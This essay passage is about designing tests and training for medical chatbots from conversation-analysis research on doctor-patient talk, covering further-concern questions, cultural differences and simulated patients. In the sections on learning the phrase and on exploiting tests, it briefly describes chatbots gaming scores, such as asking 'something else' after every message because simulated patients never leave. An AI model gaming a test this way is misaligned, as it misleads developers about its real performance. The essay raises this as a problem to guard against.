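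To train a chatbot to ask about further concerns, a developer could give some simulated patients a second problem that they mention only if the chatbot asks in time. When asked, the simulated patients should report another concern about as often as real users do. The chatbot would earn points for dealing with the second problem, not for asking about it.

### Learning the phrase without its function

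Scoring the result this way is also the best protection against a model that learns to write "Is there something else?" and ignores the answer. People also sometimes ask the question without inviting an answer. Barnes and Woods describe American doctors who asked about final concerns while typing or standing up to end the visit.

In *What is “conversational” about conversational technologies, products, and services?*, Stokoe, Albert and Pearl (2026) describe how OpenAI, when it launched GPT-4o, cited a study of the short gaps between turns in conversation and treated the average gap as a speed to match. One of the researchers on that study objected that delays carry meaning, as patients' pauses do in the clinic.

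Stokoe and colleagues also gave a language model the opening of a real call to a holiday company, in which a woman joked that she was "a lady of a certain age" who struggled with the website. The salesperson laughed and let her continue, and she explained that she was trying to book. The model replied with a greeting, sympathy, several reassurances, an offer of help and two questions. A rubric that counted expressions of empathy could easily have scored this reply above the salesperson's.

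Models can also learn to exploit a test that scores results. A chatbot might ask whether there is "something else" after every message, because simulated patients never get annoyed and leave. The developer has to penalise repeated questions and count how many real users give up.

### What coding leaves out

Some conversation analysts would object to scoring conversations at all. Stokoe and colleagues compare conversations to pebbles on a beach, which analysts can describe but have no reason to call good or bad. A criterion based only on wording would also pass a chatbot that used the right words in the wrong place. "Is there something else?" is an invitation after a user has described a sore knee, but would sound like a dismissal straight after a user has mentioned a miscarriage.

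However, developers have to choose some wording, and they can count unaddressed concerns without a theory of good conversation. They can keep much of the context by specifying where a question belongs and having raters read the messages before and after it. Someone should also read a sample of the conversations that passed in full, because a grading model may make the same mistake thousands of times.

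Turning findings into tests and training works better for some chatbot behaviors than for others. Raters can usually agree on whether a chatbot asked a question before giving advice. They will find it harder to agree on whether a reply to a grieving user was kind, and a list of required phrases would probably make such replies worse.

### Visits that run differently

Most of the evidence comes from the United States and Britain, and visits elsewhere can follow different patterns. Barnes and Woods report that Korean doctors most often open with a question that translates as "Where does it hurt that (made you) come in?" Patients give shorter accounts in reply, and the doctor starts taking the history sooner. When patients in a Danish study raised an extra concern late in the visit, doctors always dealt with it. Korean patients rarely raised extra concerns late in the visit, and their doctors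 tended to keep moving towards ending it.

At children's doctor visits, Chinese parents pushed openly for treatment more often than American parents did, most commonly by asking about antibiotics. One mother who had resisted antibiotic tablets told the doctor she preferred a drip, and the doctor then offered one. A chatbot prepared only for hints might handle such a request badly.

The review includes only one Brazilian study, of three doctors and 103 patients. *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations* (Shailya, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate study of how 109 physicians disclosed a leukaemia diagnosis. American physicians were more likely to name the diagnosis directly, while those in Brazil, Argentina and India more often disclosed it in stages or told a family member first.

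These differences limit some targets more than others. Users everywhere need to know which symptoms are an emergency, but the effect of "something else" depends on English grammar, and a translation may not encourage a "yes" in the same way. A target for a Korean chatbot can keep the purpose of giving users an early chance to raise a second problem, but the developer would have to find the wording from Korean recordings and then test it with Korean users.

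Testing a chatbot on simulated patients can hide problems it would have with real ones. Shailya and colleagues found that patients participated more and doctors kept firmer control in Indian consultations than in American ones. When language models wrote Indian consultations, the dialogues often drifted towards the American pattern, with doctors who explained too much and patients who gave formulaic thanks. A chatbot could therefore pass a test in Hindi with a simulated patient who behaves more like an American one.

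Some developers build tests around a local service instead. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes simulated users for a Kenyan chatbot that coaches people with diabetes. Some of these users mention emergency symptoms during a routine question about diet, and others can't afford what the chatbot recommends.

### Whose example and whose norms

Doctors' ordinary practice is often a poor model as well. The American doctors described earlier seldom asked about further concerns early in a visit. Barnes and Woods also cite a British study in which doctors tended to word questions about suicide risk in a way that favoured a "no problem" answer. A chatbot trained to imitate transcripts could learn both habits.

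Conversation analysts also record what happens when a few doctors do something different, so developers can train chatbots on those less common practices instead of on what doctors usually do. The trial of "something else", for example, tested a question that doctors rarely asked. Li and colleagues' results lend some support to this approach, because models that learned from pairs of better and worse questions led to more correct diagnoses than models that only imitated questions people had written.

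Someone still has to decide what makes a reply better. OpenAI relies on a network of more than 260 physicians, whose reviews of over 700,000 sample replies feed into its rubrics. Physicians are well placed to judge whether a reply misses a warning sign, but they are less reliable judges of how the reply feels to a patient, since AMIE's patients rated its empathy lower than a panel of physicians did.

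*Which AI doctor would you like to see?* (Zohny, Allen and colleagues, 2025) suggests letting patients choose the style of their AI doctor. The researchers had GPT-4 write conversations between a doctor and a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer in four styles. A paternalistic doctor recommends what seems best for her, and an informative one gives her the facts and leaves her to decide. An interpretive doctor helps her work out what she values, while a deliberative one also argues for some values over others. In the GPT-4 conversations, the paternalistic doctor pressed her to have her breast removed. The interpretive doctor asked what mattered most in her life, and she talked about her job and her children.

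GPT-4 wrote both the patient's and the doctor's parts, so this shows that a model can imitate the styles but not whether patients would choose well or do better. Zohny and colleagues warn that such a chatbot could reinforce patients' biases or manipulate them.

Users can reasonably choose how much detail they get, how firmly the chatbot recommends a treatment and whether it asks about other concerns. They should not be able to switch off emergency warnings or make the chatbot agree that antibiotics cure colds. Clinicians should set the criteria for safety and medical accuracy, but users should help write the criteria for how the chatbot talks to them.
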